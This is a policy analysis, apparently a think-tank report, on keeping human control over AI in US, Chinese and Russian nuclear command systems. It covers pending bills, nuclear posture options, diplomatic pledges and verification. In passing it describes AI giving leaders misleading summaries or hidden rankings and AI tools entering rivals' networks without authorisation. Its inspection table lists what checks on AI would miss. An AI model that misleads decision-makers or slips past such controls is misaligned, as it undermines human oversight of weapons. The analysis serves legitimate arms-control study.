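Several bills would restrict autonomous weapons. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* (2026) describes the bill's aim as keeping them under meaningful human control. Gillibrand's bill would ban autonomous weapons except in listed cases, such as defending bases and ships against incoming fire. Congress would have to vote to approve any other system, and the Pentagon would first have to explain how it would prevent "flash wars,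 or unintended escalation".

The Senate committee chose a looser rule. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the existing directive that has never been clearly defined, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of autonomy and AI. The committee did add some concrete provisions, such as a way to stop a weapon, manual control as a backup, and records of how the software chose its targets. In October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to put robust limits in the final NDAA.

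A strict rule would make US forces less effective, because missile defences may have seconds to react and an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. The nuclear argument supports a narrower rule that would restrict those forces less. Congress could require a person to approve each attack on targets that might be nuclear or might belong to an enemy's warning and command systems. Commanders would need to identify those targets, but they often could not tell whether a DF-26 launcher was nuclear, so the rule would have to cover every launcher of that type.

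### The case against limits

Opponents can argue that limits would prevent the military from using AI to make warning safer. AI might reduce false alarms and give a president more time, and participants in the February meeting saw possible uses for it in monitoring and warning. This objection is strong against a broad ban on AI in nuclear command and control, but none of the main bills contains one. The launch ban would not affect warning. Requirements for testing and separate sensor displays would delay a better system but not forbid it.

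A second concern is that US law binds only the United States. If China or Russia used AI to plan faster, American restraint might become a disadvantage. This would matter little for the launch decision, because US submarines can retaliate after an attack, so the country does not need a machine to decide in seconds. It would matter more for conventional weapons and for finding mobile missiles, where speed affects who wins. Rivals would also learn more about US practice from a public law than from a classified policy, although they could not verify that the Pentagon was obeying it.

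The hardest objection to answer is that phrases such as "meaningful human control" are too vague to enforce. Nuclear operations are secret, few people outside government could bring a lawsuit, and the Pentagon would interpret most of the wording itself. Congress has some leverage through its control of spending. If it bars spending on a particular use, as the 2023 bill would have done, officials who approve it can face penalties under federal budget law, and the GAO can audit the accounts.

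Congress can also write rules that an inspector could check by looking at a screen. It could require that officers always see satellite and radar results separately, that a list of strike options always includes waiting, and that a written dissent reaches the president in its author's words. An inspector could establish within an hour whether a system complied, which nobody can do with a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Such rules would not guarantee good judgement, and designers could comply with them while still making the software's recommendation more prominent than the other options.

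## Would changes in US nuclear policy lower the risk?

Limits on AI in American systems would do little to reassure a Chinese leader who fears that American AI has located China's missiles. Changes in nuclear policy might reassure that leader, and some would make a false alarm less dangerous no matter what software produced it. The United States could promise never to use nuclear weapons first, stop planning to launch on warning, make its own forces harder to find, or refrain from tracking its rivals' forces.

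The Trump administration is reviewing its nuclear strategy, which could affect all of these. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has said the public will not see the result, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Official documents from 2022 and 2024 therefore remain the best public guide on most points.

### A pledge not to use nuclear weapons first

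A no-first-use pledge would rule out both a nuclear first strike to disarm an enemy and a limited one to stop a conventional invasion. During the 2020 campaign, Joe Biden favoured a related declaration that the "sole purpose" of US nuclear weapons is to deter or answer a nuclear attack.

US policy permits first use. Under the Trump administration's 2018 review, the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States might use nuclear weapons could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. Colby told senators in March 2026 that this policy was "very good", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports. In August, Colby and Correll, the head of Strategic Command, confirmed that it would not change.

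Chaudhry and Klein expect a pledge to ease tensions and reduce the risk that a rival misreads an ambiguous move. They also think it would help officials spot false intelligence, since a forged order for an American first strike would contradict declared policy. US policy allows a nuclear response to attacks on warning and command systems, so an AI-aided intrusion blamed on the wrong country could in theory lead to a nuclear strike. A pledge would remove that option, but also whatever deterrent effect it has on hackers.

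The main objection to a US no-first-use pledge is that rivals would not believe it. US officials doubt China's own pledge. China calls its no-first-use policy "the most practical measure of transparency", in a statement reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). But Gebara (2026), an Air Force general, told a House subcommittee that China's move towards launch on warning would give its leaders new options for nuclear coercion despite the pledge.

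Bayes' rule shows why a pledge alone achieves so little. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 10% chance that Washington is planning a disarming strike. They expect a government planning one to make the pledge 80% of the time, to mislead them, and a government not planning one to make it 90% of the time. Hearing the pledge should lower their estimate only to about 9%. If Washington also gave up weapons it would need for such a strike, and they thought a government planning one would do that only 10% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 1%.

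Chinese officials have reasons to start with a high estimate. Colby co-wrote a 2022 report recommending plans for limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and arms factories (Liang 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). Neither Colby nor Correll has made clear whether the new short-range weapons they want would be used to start a nuclear exchange or only to respond to one.

Another objection comes from US allies. An ally that lost confidence in US protection might build nuclear weapons of its own. The Biden administration studied no first use and sole purpose and rejected both in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). It concluded that either policy would create "an unacceptable level of risk", because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage and some allies were especially vulnerable to them. Air & Space Forces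 Magazine's *DOD Aims to Improve Missile Defense, Modernize Nuclear Weapons* (2022) reported that allies had raised concerns before the decision. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) also recommends keeping the first-use option and some ambiguity about when the United States would use it.

Allies do not all need the same thing, however. Artur Kacprzyk of the Polish Institute of International Affairs, interviewed by Górski in *F-35s and new missiles*, explained the demand for limited nuclear options as a way to respond proportionately to a Russian nuclear attack. A pledge would still allow that response, but an ally that feared losing a conventional war or suffering a chemical or biological attack would lose the possibility of a US nuclear response in those cases.

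A no-first-use pledge would not prevent a war started by a false alarm, because a president who launched on a mistaken warning would believe that the other side had fired first. China could likewise adopt launch on warning without intending to break its own pledge, but a false alarm could still lead it to strike first.

### Launch on warning and alert levels

If, instead of launching on warning, a president waits until warheads are due to land, around minute 30 on Blair's timetable, a false alarm will become clear because nothing lands. This is true for any error in the warning system, whether it comes from a faulty chip or an AI model that has misread both kinds of sensor.

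If a president waits, a real attack could destroy the silo missiles and their 400 or so warheads. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America*, using figures from around 2022, counts four or five submarines on "hard alert", meaning ready to fire at short notice. At the average load of about 83 warheads each, they would carry between 330 and 420. A completely successful strike on the silos might therefore destroy about half of the missile warheads available for quick use. The United States could still retaliate with the rest, and with those on any other submarines at sea.

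The stronger argument for keeping the option is that an attacker must now allow for hitting empty silos. If it knew the missiles would stay put, it could count on destroying them. This matters more for Russia than for China, because a strike with two warheads per silo takes 800 warheads, and China has about 620 in total.

The Pentagon already plays down launch on warning. Under the 2022 review, the United States keeps the ability to launch during an attack but "does not rely on" doing so, and designs its forces "to withstand an initial attack". The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) repeats the point and instructs officials to keep reducing any pressure to launch under attack. Neither document forbids a president to launch under attack, and the officers in an emergency conference would still face the same deadline. A president could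 change that by ordering planners to treat waiting as the default and to prepare for it in exercises.

Congress has shown interest before. In 2018 the House wanted a study of giving launch under attack a smaller role in US planning, but a compromise with the Senate turned this into a study of ways to give the president more time. The resulting report, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, advised against giving up the option of quick use. They argued that it makes an attack less likely and that a president might need it in extreme circumstances. They proposed better preparation instead:

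- a handbook for the first hours of a nuclear crisis;
- training for the president's senior advisers;
- more reliable links between the president and those advisers;
- more non-nuclear weapons ready for quick use.

They also proposed better tools for presenting critical information to a president. Today such a tool would probably use AI, which could introduce misleading summaries and hidden weightings.

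These steps would help a president use seven minutes well, but would not add much time. According to the report, even with a policy of waiting out an attack, a president might want to act quickly to destroy enemy weapons before the enemy could fire them. AI could strengthen that temptation, because a launcher's known position is useful for only a few minutes.

Lowering alert levels, or "de-alerting", would go further because it would physically prevent a quick launch, for example by storing warheads away from the missiles. The United States keeps its land-based missiles on day-to-day alert and some of its submarines at sea. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review argues that reducing these alert levels could give an adversary more incentive to attack, or to threaten the United States by raising its own readiness.

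Suppose two rivals store their warheads apart from their missiles and each needs a day to reload. If one starts secretly and the other notices six hours later, the first side's missiles will be armed for six hours while the other's are not. Each side would have a reason to start reloading at the first sign of trouble, and the other would see this as preparation for war. Submarines at sea would reduce the danger, since neither side could disarm the other during the gap. This objection to de-alerting is therefore weaker for the United States and Russia than for a country that relies on land-based missiles. But de-alerting would work best if both sides did it and could watch each other, while a decision not to launch on warning protects against American mistakes even if no other country knows about it.

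### Making forces harder to find

A president has less reason to rush a launch decision if US nuclear weapons and the systems for commanding them would survive an attack. Chambers and colleagues recommend making the survival of both a priority. The new Columbia-class submarines and the modernisation of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) serve this purpose, though neither programme began as a response to AI.

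Pentagon officials also describe the silo missiles as "highly survivable", in the words of Kadlec (2026), a senior official who testified to Congress in April. This makes more sense as a claim about the whole force than about any single missile. Silos are usually considered easy targets, but an attacker would have to hit hundreds of them at once, which Kadlec calls "an impossibly high bar". AI that locates weapons would not help the attacker do this, because the silos' locations are already known.

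Better communications don't threaten a rival, but whether hiding weapons reassures one depends on what those weapons can do. A quiet submarine in mid-ocean mainly protects the ability to retaliate, but the same submarine could approach a rival's coast unseen and give the rival's leaders much less warning of an attack. Decoys and cover for weapons at home are easier for a rival to accept, although they would also make it harder to count weapons under a treaty.

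The planned nuclear cruise missile for Navy vessels has both effects. Biden's 2022 review cancelled it, but the programme survived, and Kadlec expects the first missiles to be ready in the early 2030s. Kadlec calls it a "survivable" regional weapon that does not depend on allies' bases. Correll told reporters that a variety of launchers would also create "ambiguity" about which weapons were in a region. That ambiguity protects the missiles, but in a war China might have to treat every vessel that could carry them as a nuclear threat, and might mistake a conventional missile launch for a nuclear attack.

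Deploying more warheads is a poor substitute for concealing them. Congress has paid for reopening missile tubes on the current submarines and ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting extra warheads on the Minuteman missiles, according to Liang. Extra warheads on submarines at sea are as safe as the submarines, but extra warheads in silos make each silo a better target. The Ban Monitor estimates that the Air Force has about 800 warheads for its 400 missiles. If it loaded them all, an attacker using two warheads per silo would destroy twice as many US warheads as it would now. The 2022 review gave this as the reason for keeping a single warhead on each missile.

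Dispersing forces in a crisis can alarm a rival, so it helps to plan and practise this in advance, as Chambers and colleagues suggest. Regular exercises would give rivals a record of dispersals that did not end in war, though an attacker could use an exercise as cover.

### Restraint in tracking an adversary's forces

Even if its own forces were perfectly hidden, the United States could frighten its rivals by learning to find their forces. It could limit this fear by not building, deploying or practising with some of the systems needed for a disarming strike.

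The United States has pursued such systems mainly for damage limitation. The 2024 guidance directs the Pentagon to maintain counterforce weapons that reduce an adversary's ability to strike "the United States and its allies and partners", and rejects a strategy of merely threatening cities. Damage limitation also matters to allies, because an American promise to defend Tokyo is easier to believe if the United States might lose two cities rather than 20 by keeping it.

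The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) replies that damage limitation makes nuclear war more likely, because Russia or China would have a reason to fire before American weapons arrived. It also blames the policy for decades of larger US and Russian arsenals. The dispute can be put as a simple calculation:

expected cities lost per year = chance of nuclear war per year × cities lost in the war

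If tracking cut the loss in a war from 20 cities to 10 but more than doubled the chance of war, it would leave Americans worse off. Supporters think counterforce weapons lower that chance by discouraging aggression, while critics think they raise it by causing panic in a crisis. Nobody has data that could settle the question.

US policy may be shifting. Liang cites an NBC report that the current review will put less emphasis on damage limitation. Colby also came close to accepting that the United States and China are vulnerable to each other when he said in Omaha that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that the United States would probably keep some ability to limit damage against either Russia or China, and was only postponing the problem of limiting damage against both at once.

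Kristensen and colleagues point out that the 2024 report left unclear whether the military had to be able to do that. The law requires the administration to send Congress a summary of any new guidance 60 days before it takes effect. On 24 November, two Democratic senators asked Hegseth for a classified briefing on the review and for written answers by 15 December, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*.

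Restraint in tracking nuclear forces is hard to define because the same tools have conventional military uses. Radar satellites that follow nuclear launchers also follow conventional ones, and sonar that finds missile submarines also protects aircraft carriers. Limits on software would also be very hard to verify, because no foreign government could tell whether American analysts had stopped looking for launchers in images they already had.

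Limits on weapons would be easier to see. The United States could decline to deploy enough armed drones or steerable warheads to threaten China's whole force of mobile launchers, and could stop its submarines from trailing Chinese missile submarines in their home waters. The United States would give up some wartime advantage, and China could respond by relaxing or by using the time to build more weapons. Washington could reasonably exempt North Korea from these limits, because damage limitation has the best chance of working against its small arsenal.

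### How the options compare

| Change | Danger it mainly reduces | Danger it leaves | Need for the other side's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-first-use pledge | A rival's fear of a deliberate US strike | A US launch on a false alarm | Very high |
| No launch on warning | A US launch caused by a sensor or AI error | A rival's own false alarms | None |
| Lower alert levels | Hasty or unauthorised launches | A race to rearm in a crisis | High, unless many submarines are at sea |
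| Forces harder to find | Pressure on a president to fire before losing weapons or communications | A rival's fear for its own forces | Low |
| Restraint in tracking | Pressure on a rival to fire early, loosen control or build more | Technical false alarms | High for software, lower for visible weapons |

The United States could begin with changes that don't require trusting other countries. Better communications and well-hidden submarines make it less risky to wait for confirmation of an attack, which strengthens the case for giving up launch on warning. A president could order that change alone and reverse it if the submarines became vulnerable.

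Those steps protect against an American mistake, but not a Russian or Chinese one. Leaders in Moscow and Beijing decide how long to wait after a warning partly by judging how much damage American weapons could do to theirs. Visible restraint is the US policy most likely to change that judgement, and it would make a later no-first-use pledge easier to believe. It is also the hardest policy to win support for in Congress, where an unnamed staff member told NBC that even the review's reported shift away from damage limitation was out of line with President Trump's promise to make the US deterrent "great again".

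## What could the United States agree with other nuclear powers?

The United States can guard against its own false alarms, but only Russian and Chinese leaders can reduce the risk that their countries launch nuclear weapons because of one. Agreements are one way to influence those leaders. So far the United States has a few short public statements about human control, a plan for an AI incident channel with China, and a promise of three-way talks on nuclear risks. No nuclear power has accepted a binding limit on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If one did, other countries would struggle to check whether it complied.

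### Similar promises in different words

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, though their wording differs. All nine took a position in December 2025 on a UN resolution about AI in nuclear command systems, and none voted for it.

| State | Public position | Vote on the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | "Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use | Against |
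| China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Abstained |
| India | The decision "should be taken by humans" | Abstained |
| Pakistan | The resolution covered too few of the risks | Abstained |
| Russia | The nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first | Against |
| North Korea | It would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system | Against |
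| Israel | It does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | Against |

The longest wording is in France, the United Kingdom and the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025). Like the US promise of 2022, it also covers warning and advice. China's wording would let software write everything a leader reads as long as the leader makes the choice. So would the wording that, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*, an Indian member of parliament gave a UN committee in October 2026.

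The Trump administration joined the three-country statement in October 2025. Eight months later, the president rescinded the domestic framework that contained a similar rule, one of the American rules behind the statement, but the promise to other governments remains in place.

### The sentence China accepted

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met on 16 November 2024. American officials had worked toward this for about two years. In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council, would not call the result an agreement. But he considered it a success that both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence.

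Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist who also took part in the interview, defended narrow restrictions like this one. He wants AI throughout NC3 because it could improve warning and detection, and would restrict it only in the decision to use nuclear weapons. The narrow wording made the restriction easier for China to accept, but it does not address misleading summaries or hidden rankings.

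Vaddi expects it to be much harder to put the statement into practice, because each side would have to learn how the other's military uses AI, which both keep secret. The two countries also had no regular forum to discuss this. China had declined to follow up on their last meeting on nuclear arms control, in November 2023, because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

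### Two accounts of Shenzhen

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety problems, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television the next day that they had agreed military AI decisions should involve humans, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

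| | American account (Bessent) | Chinese account (Xinhua) |
|---|---|---|
| What the leaders said | Humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" | The two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" |
| What it covers | Military decisions | AI in general |
| How it describes the result | Trump and Xi agreed | Xi told Trump |

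Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional war, but weaker because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Xinhua's version could apply equally to a chatbot or a missile. Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons.

Neither government released a written agreement on human control in military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither had explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 sentence therefore remains the two countries' clearest joint statement on the subject.

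Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting the same day. In a joint statement, the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated the line, first endorsed by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement set out no steps. The Arms Control Association lists its other main points as UN reform, oil production and criticism of the International Criminal Court. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, said in AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) that the meeting could at best start a process.

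### Russia and the end of New START

Russia opposed the UN resolution because it thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject before the General Assembly took it up, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. That leaves room for talks in a smaller group, but Washington and Moscow have had little contact of this kind. The United States broke off their strategic stability dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia also has a practical reason for caution, because a strict definition of human control could force it to change Perimeter, its semi-automatic retaliation system.

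New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both sides had also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of checking compliance, and that promise lapsed with the treaty.

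Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. China has little reason to accept a common limit, since it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Trump told Fox News that China had asked the United States to cut 2,000 weapons in return for China stopping its build-up. That dispute is about the size of arsenals, so it need not delay talks about AI.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is another possible forum that has also produced little. The five nuclear powers it recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) could have presented a joint AI pledge at its 2026 review conference, but the conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. The five have been holding closed consultations on AI risks within the treaty's review process, according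 to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a Russian outlet's summary of other organisations' reporting.

### The General Assembly's resolution

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution, demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that prevent AI from initiating a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six nuclear-armed states, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it.

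The United States, Britain and France objected that Mexico's resolution did not reflect AI's possible benefits. Its supporters could probably meet that objection with different wording. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, has acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately. The resolution's scope is a harder problem, because control over command systems covers far more than the launch decision, including automatic warning sensors.

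Washington has also become more hostile to UN work on military AI in general. It voted for a broader resolution in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, warning of a "global governance regime", as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Yet the five recognised nuclear powers seem more willing to fund discussion than to accept instructions. All five have helped to fund a new centre on AI and security at the UN's disarmament research institute, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026).

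States without nuclear weapons keep pressing nuclear states to ensure human control of all weapons. The 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons made that call on 4 December 2026, but all nine nuclear states boycotted the conference, The Straits Times reported in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### A joint pledge and an agreed definition

The easiest next step would be a joint pledge by the five recognised nuclear powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* proposed one in February 2025, drawing on three years of talks among experts from the five countries. Under the proposal, technical officials would meet periodically and senior leaders at least every two years, and the pledge would eventually become a wider agreement.

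In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts called from Rome on governments and AI developers to prevent the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. Kimball, who spoke at the laureates' meeting, wants the major nuclear states to commit formally to "effective human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. In a proposal published by the Arms Control Association, he also calls for technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks would need careful design, since a faulty one could block a valid presidential order.

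Four of the five have already made some form of the pledge, so the main diplomatic task would be to bring in Russia. But if the five settled for the easiest wording to accept, the pledge would cover only the final decision, and it would leave out more vulnerable states such as North Korea and Pakistan. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that India said in October it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement, so India might be open to joining a wider pledge on AI.

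A more useful pledge would require a person to give the launch order after an attack has begun, which would rule out the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed for an American "dead hand". It would probably still allow Russia's Perimeter system, because an officer in a bunker makes the last decision.

Governments could work towards a shared definition of human control by applying their own wording to the same hypothetical systems. They could consider, for example, whether a president who picks the top item on an AI-ranked list has control, and whether software may reassign a target without human approval when a missile fails. Each government could answer without revealing whether it has such a system. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council set a precedent in 2015 by publishing a joint glossary of nuclear terms. The Federation of American Scientists suggests terminology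 as one of the subjects for building confidence between governments.

### Exchanges on testing and failures

Nuclear powers could share how they test AI without sharing the AI itself. American and Chinese engineers might compare ways to plant errors in exercises and measure how often officers notice them. They could also discuss old failures in detail, as historians can now do with the false alarms of 1979 and 1983.

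Current failures are more sensitive. If the United States told Russia that American software mistook a certain pattern of sunlight for a missile, Russia would learn how to cause a false alarm or hide a real launch. Governments could report such a fault after repairing it, but doing so would still reveal something about the sensors. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Officials could publish general reports more easily than admit a foreign auditor.

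The Federation of American Scientists recommends recurring talks that include outside experts, and exchanges with allies from the start. Britain and France would be natural partners because they already use the same wording as the United States. But exchanges with Russia and China would be the most useful, because a mistake by either country could send missiles towards the United States.

### Incident notices and hotlines

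In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States has no equivalent agreement with China. The AI incident channel announced in September could carry similar notices if both governments extended it to nuclear systems. They would need to agree on what to report, such as a software fault that changed the alert status of forces or an AI tool that entered the other side's network without authorisation.

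Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the crews monitoring for missile attacks. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who treated the launch as a possible missile attack. Any new arrangement should therefore connect warning centres as well as foreign ministries.

Leaders can also communicate directly. The Washington-Moscow hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, carries text, not voice. Text gives leaders time to think and translators time to work, and encrypted messages are harder to forge than a voice, which AI can clone. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon.

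At Shenzhen, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three largest nuclear powers, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. CATALINK, a concept from the California think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, would go further by connecting all nuclear states through simple, secure devices that keep working when ordinary networks fail. One shared network would avoid the need for 36 separate lines to connect every pair of the nine nuclear states. An open design would let each government check the system for hidden access.

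A hotline is useful for explaining an ambiguous event, such as a test launch or a lost satellite, and in crises that last hours or days. It cannot prove that no attack is under way, because a government that had launched missiles would also deny attacking.

### Staying out of each other's command systems

Nuclear powers could also promise not to hack, jam or attack each other's warning and command systems. This would address the fear that an intrusion is preparation for a disarming strike. But these systems also serve conventional forces, and each government wants to spy on the others' systems. The United States would also have to reconcile the promise with its plans for stopping missiles before launch.

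If governments mostly kept to a ban, false scares could become rarer but more frightening. In the earlier example of wartime hacking, ordinary intruders turned up 5% of the time, and finding an intruder raised the estimated chance of a strike from 10% to 53%. If a ban cut the 5% to 1%, false scares would be only a fifth as common, but finding an intruder would raise the estimate to 85%. A ban would therefore work best with a hotline through which the accused government could respond.

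Attackers can also hide their identity, so a third party could break the ban and leave others to take the blame. A ban on disruption might last longer than a ban on all intrusion, because governments are unlikely to give up spying. However, an intruder who begins by spying can often do damage later.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Limits on military software would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines, and New START inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on a chosen missile. The objects they counted were large, hard to move secretly and easy to recognize. But a military can copy software in seconds, store it on an ordinary computer and replace it after the inspectors leave.

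Reading the code would not solve the problem either. Inspectors could understand software built on fixed rules, but they could not tell from the numbers inside a trained model how it would behave in an unfamiliar crisis. A government would also refuse to let them look, for fear of revealing weaknesses. Missile inspections involved a similar conflict between openness and secrecy, but inspectors could count covered warheads without seeing their design.

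A single violation could also matter more under an agreement on automated launch than under one on missile numbers. Suppose a country has 100 relevant sites and inspectors choose 18 at random each year, the number of inspections New START allowed. If the country cheats at ten sites, the inspectors have an 88% chance of visiting at least one of them. If it cheats at one, the chance is only 18%. Inspectors can tolerate missing one extra missile because it would hardly change the nuclear balance, but a single computer able to order an automatic launch could matter more than a hundred hidden missiles.

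Inspectors who work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can track uranium and plutonium, and they know roughly how much a bomb requires. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that there is no similar threshold for how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous, and that the danger also depends on the system's data, training and design. An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would therefore have no equally clear quantity to measure.

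### What inspectors could still check

Inspectors can check physical safeguards without reading secret code. Pravda.Ru describes proposals to isolate launch systems from networks that run analytical AI, and to pass intelligence to command centres only through "data diodes", devices that let data travel in only one direction. An inspector could test such a device with a harmless signal.

| Check | What it could show | What it could miss |
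|---|---|---|
| Watching a launch exercise | Crews check the order and turn their keys | A separate automatic route |
| Testing a one-way data link | The analytical software cannot send commands back through that link | Software that misleads the people reading its output |
| Comparing software "fingerprints" | Nobody has changed the approved program | What the program does, and other programs elsewhere |
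| Exchanging policies and training manuals | What crews are supposed to do | Secret orders |
| Ordinary intelligence gathering | Suspicious purchases, tests or statements by insiders | A small, well-protected programme |

A software fingerprint is a short code calculated from a program, which changes if anyone alters the program. Two governments could exchange fingerprints in advance and check them against the software at later inspections. Inspectors would still need a trustworthy way to calculate the code on the other country's secret computer, and they could not be sure that the computer they examined was the one the military would use in a war.

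An inspector who saw everything at an American Minuteman base, including the underground launch crews, could still miss that an aircraft can launch the missiles by radio. Perimeter, a Soviet launch system, is a reason for caution about relying on intelligence, because the Western public learned of it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

These checks work better together. To cheat, a country would have to build a hidden launch route, train people to maintain it and keep all of them quiet. Inspectors could not prove that no such route existed, but they could make one more expensive to build and more likely to be exposed.

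### Is an unverifiable pledge worth having?

The value of an unverifiable pledge depends on how much a government could gain by breaking it. A government that cares only about its own advantage would break a pledge when:

gain from cheating > chance of discovery × cost if discovered

If the chance of discovery is only 5%, the harm from being caught has to be more than 20 times the gain from cheating to prevent it. That is a serious obstacle for a promise not to use AI to find mobile launchers, since the military advantage could be large. But a country with submarines that can survive an attack may be worse off if it lets AI launch nuclear weapons, in which case its government has reason to keep a promise not to do so even if nobody can check.

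A state that expects an enemy to kill its leaders in a first strike may see a large benefit in automating nuclear retaliation. The states whose promises not to do this would reduce the most danger are therefore the least likely to make or keep them.

A pledge can still influence a government from inside, because an officer who objects to a new automatic system can cite it, as can a legislator asking for an explanation. Vaddi and McGuire recalled that the American commitment began as one sentence in the 2022 nuclear review, when some Pentagon officials found the idea odd. Britain, France and China later accepted versions of it, and the subject is now on the UN's agenda.

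Past pledges that could not be verified have had mixed results. In 1994 the United States and Russia said they would stop aiming their missiles at each other, but neither could confirm that the other had done so, and crews could restore the targets within minutes. The change mainly reduced the harm an accidental launch would cause. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it. A pledge is dangerous if it persuades other governments to stop checking for violations.

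### A binding treaty

A treaty would last longer than a statement by two presidents and could set up regular meetings, incident notices and inspections. The U.S. Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds vote, and the Trump administration already objects to much weaker UN texts. Russia wants the nuclear powers to talk first, and China has usually demanded deep cuts by the United States and Russia before it will negotiate over weapons.

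A narrow treaty would have the best chance. It could prohibit automatic launch, require notice of serious faults in warning systems and keep a crisis line open, without restricting AI in maintenance or image analysis. Governments could start observing these terms before a treaty exists and add inspections later. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends taking small steps instead of waiting for a single comprehensive institution.

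Limits on arsenals would remain easier to verify than limits on software, and AI could help verify them by sorting satellite images of silos and bases. Arsenal limits could also address the vulnerability to a first strike that makes automation attractive. For example, limiting each silo missile to one warhead would make a first strike less rewarding whatever software either side used, and inspectors already know how to count warheads.
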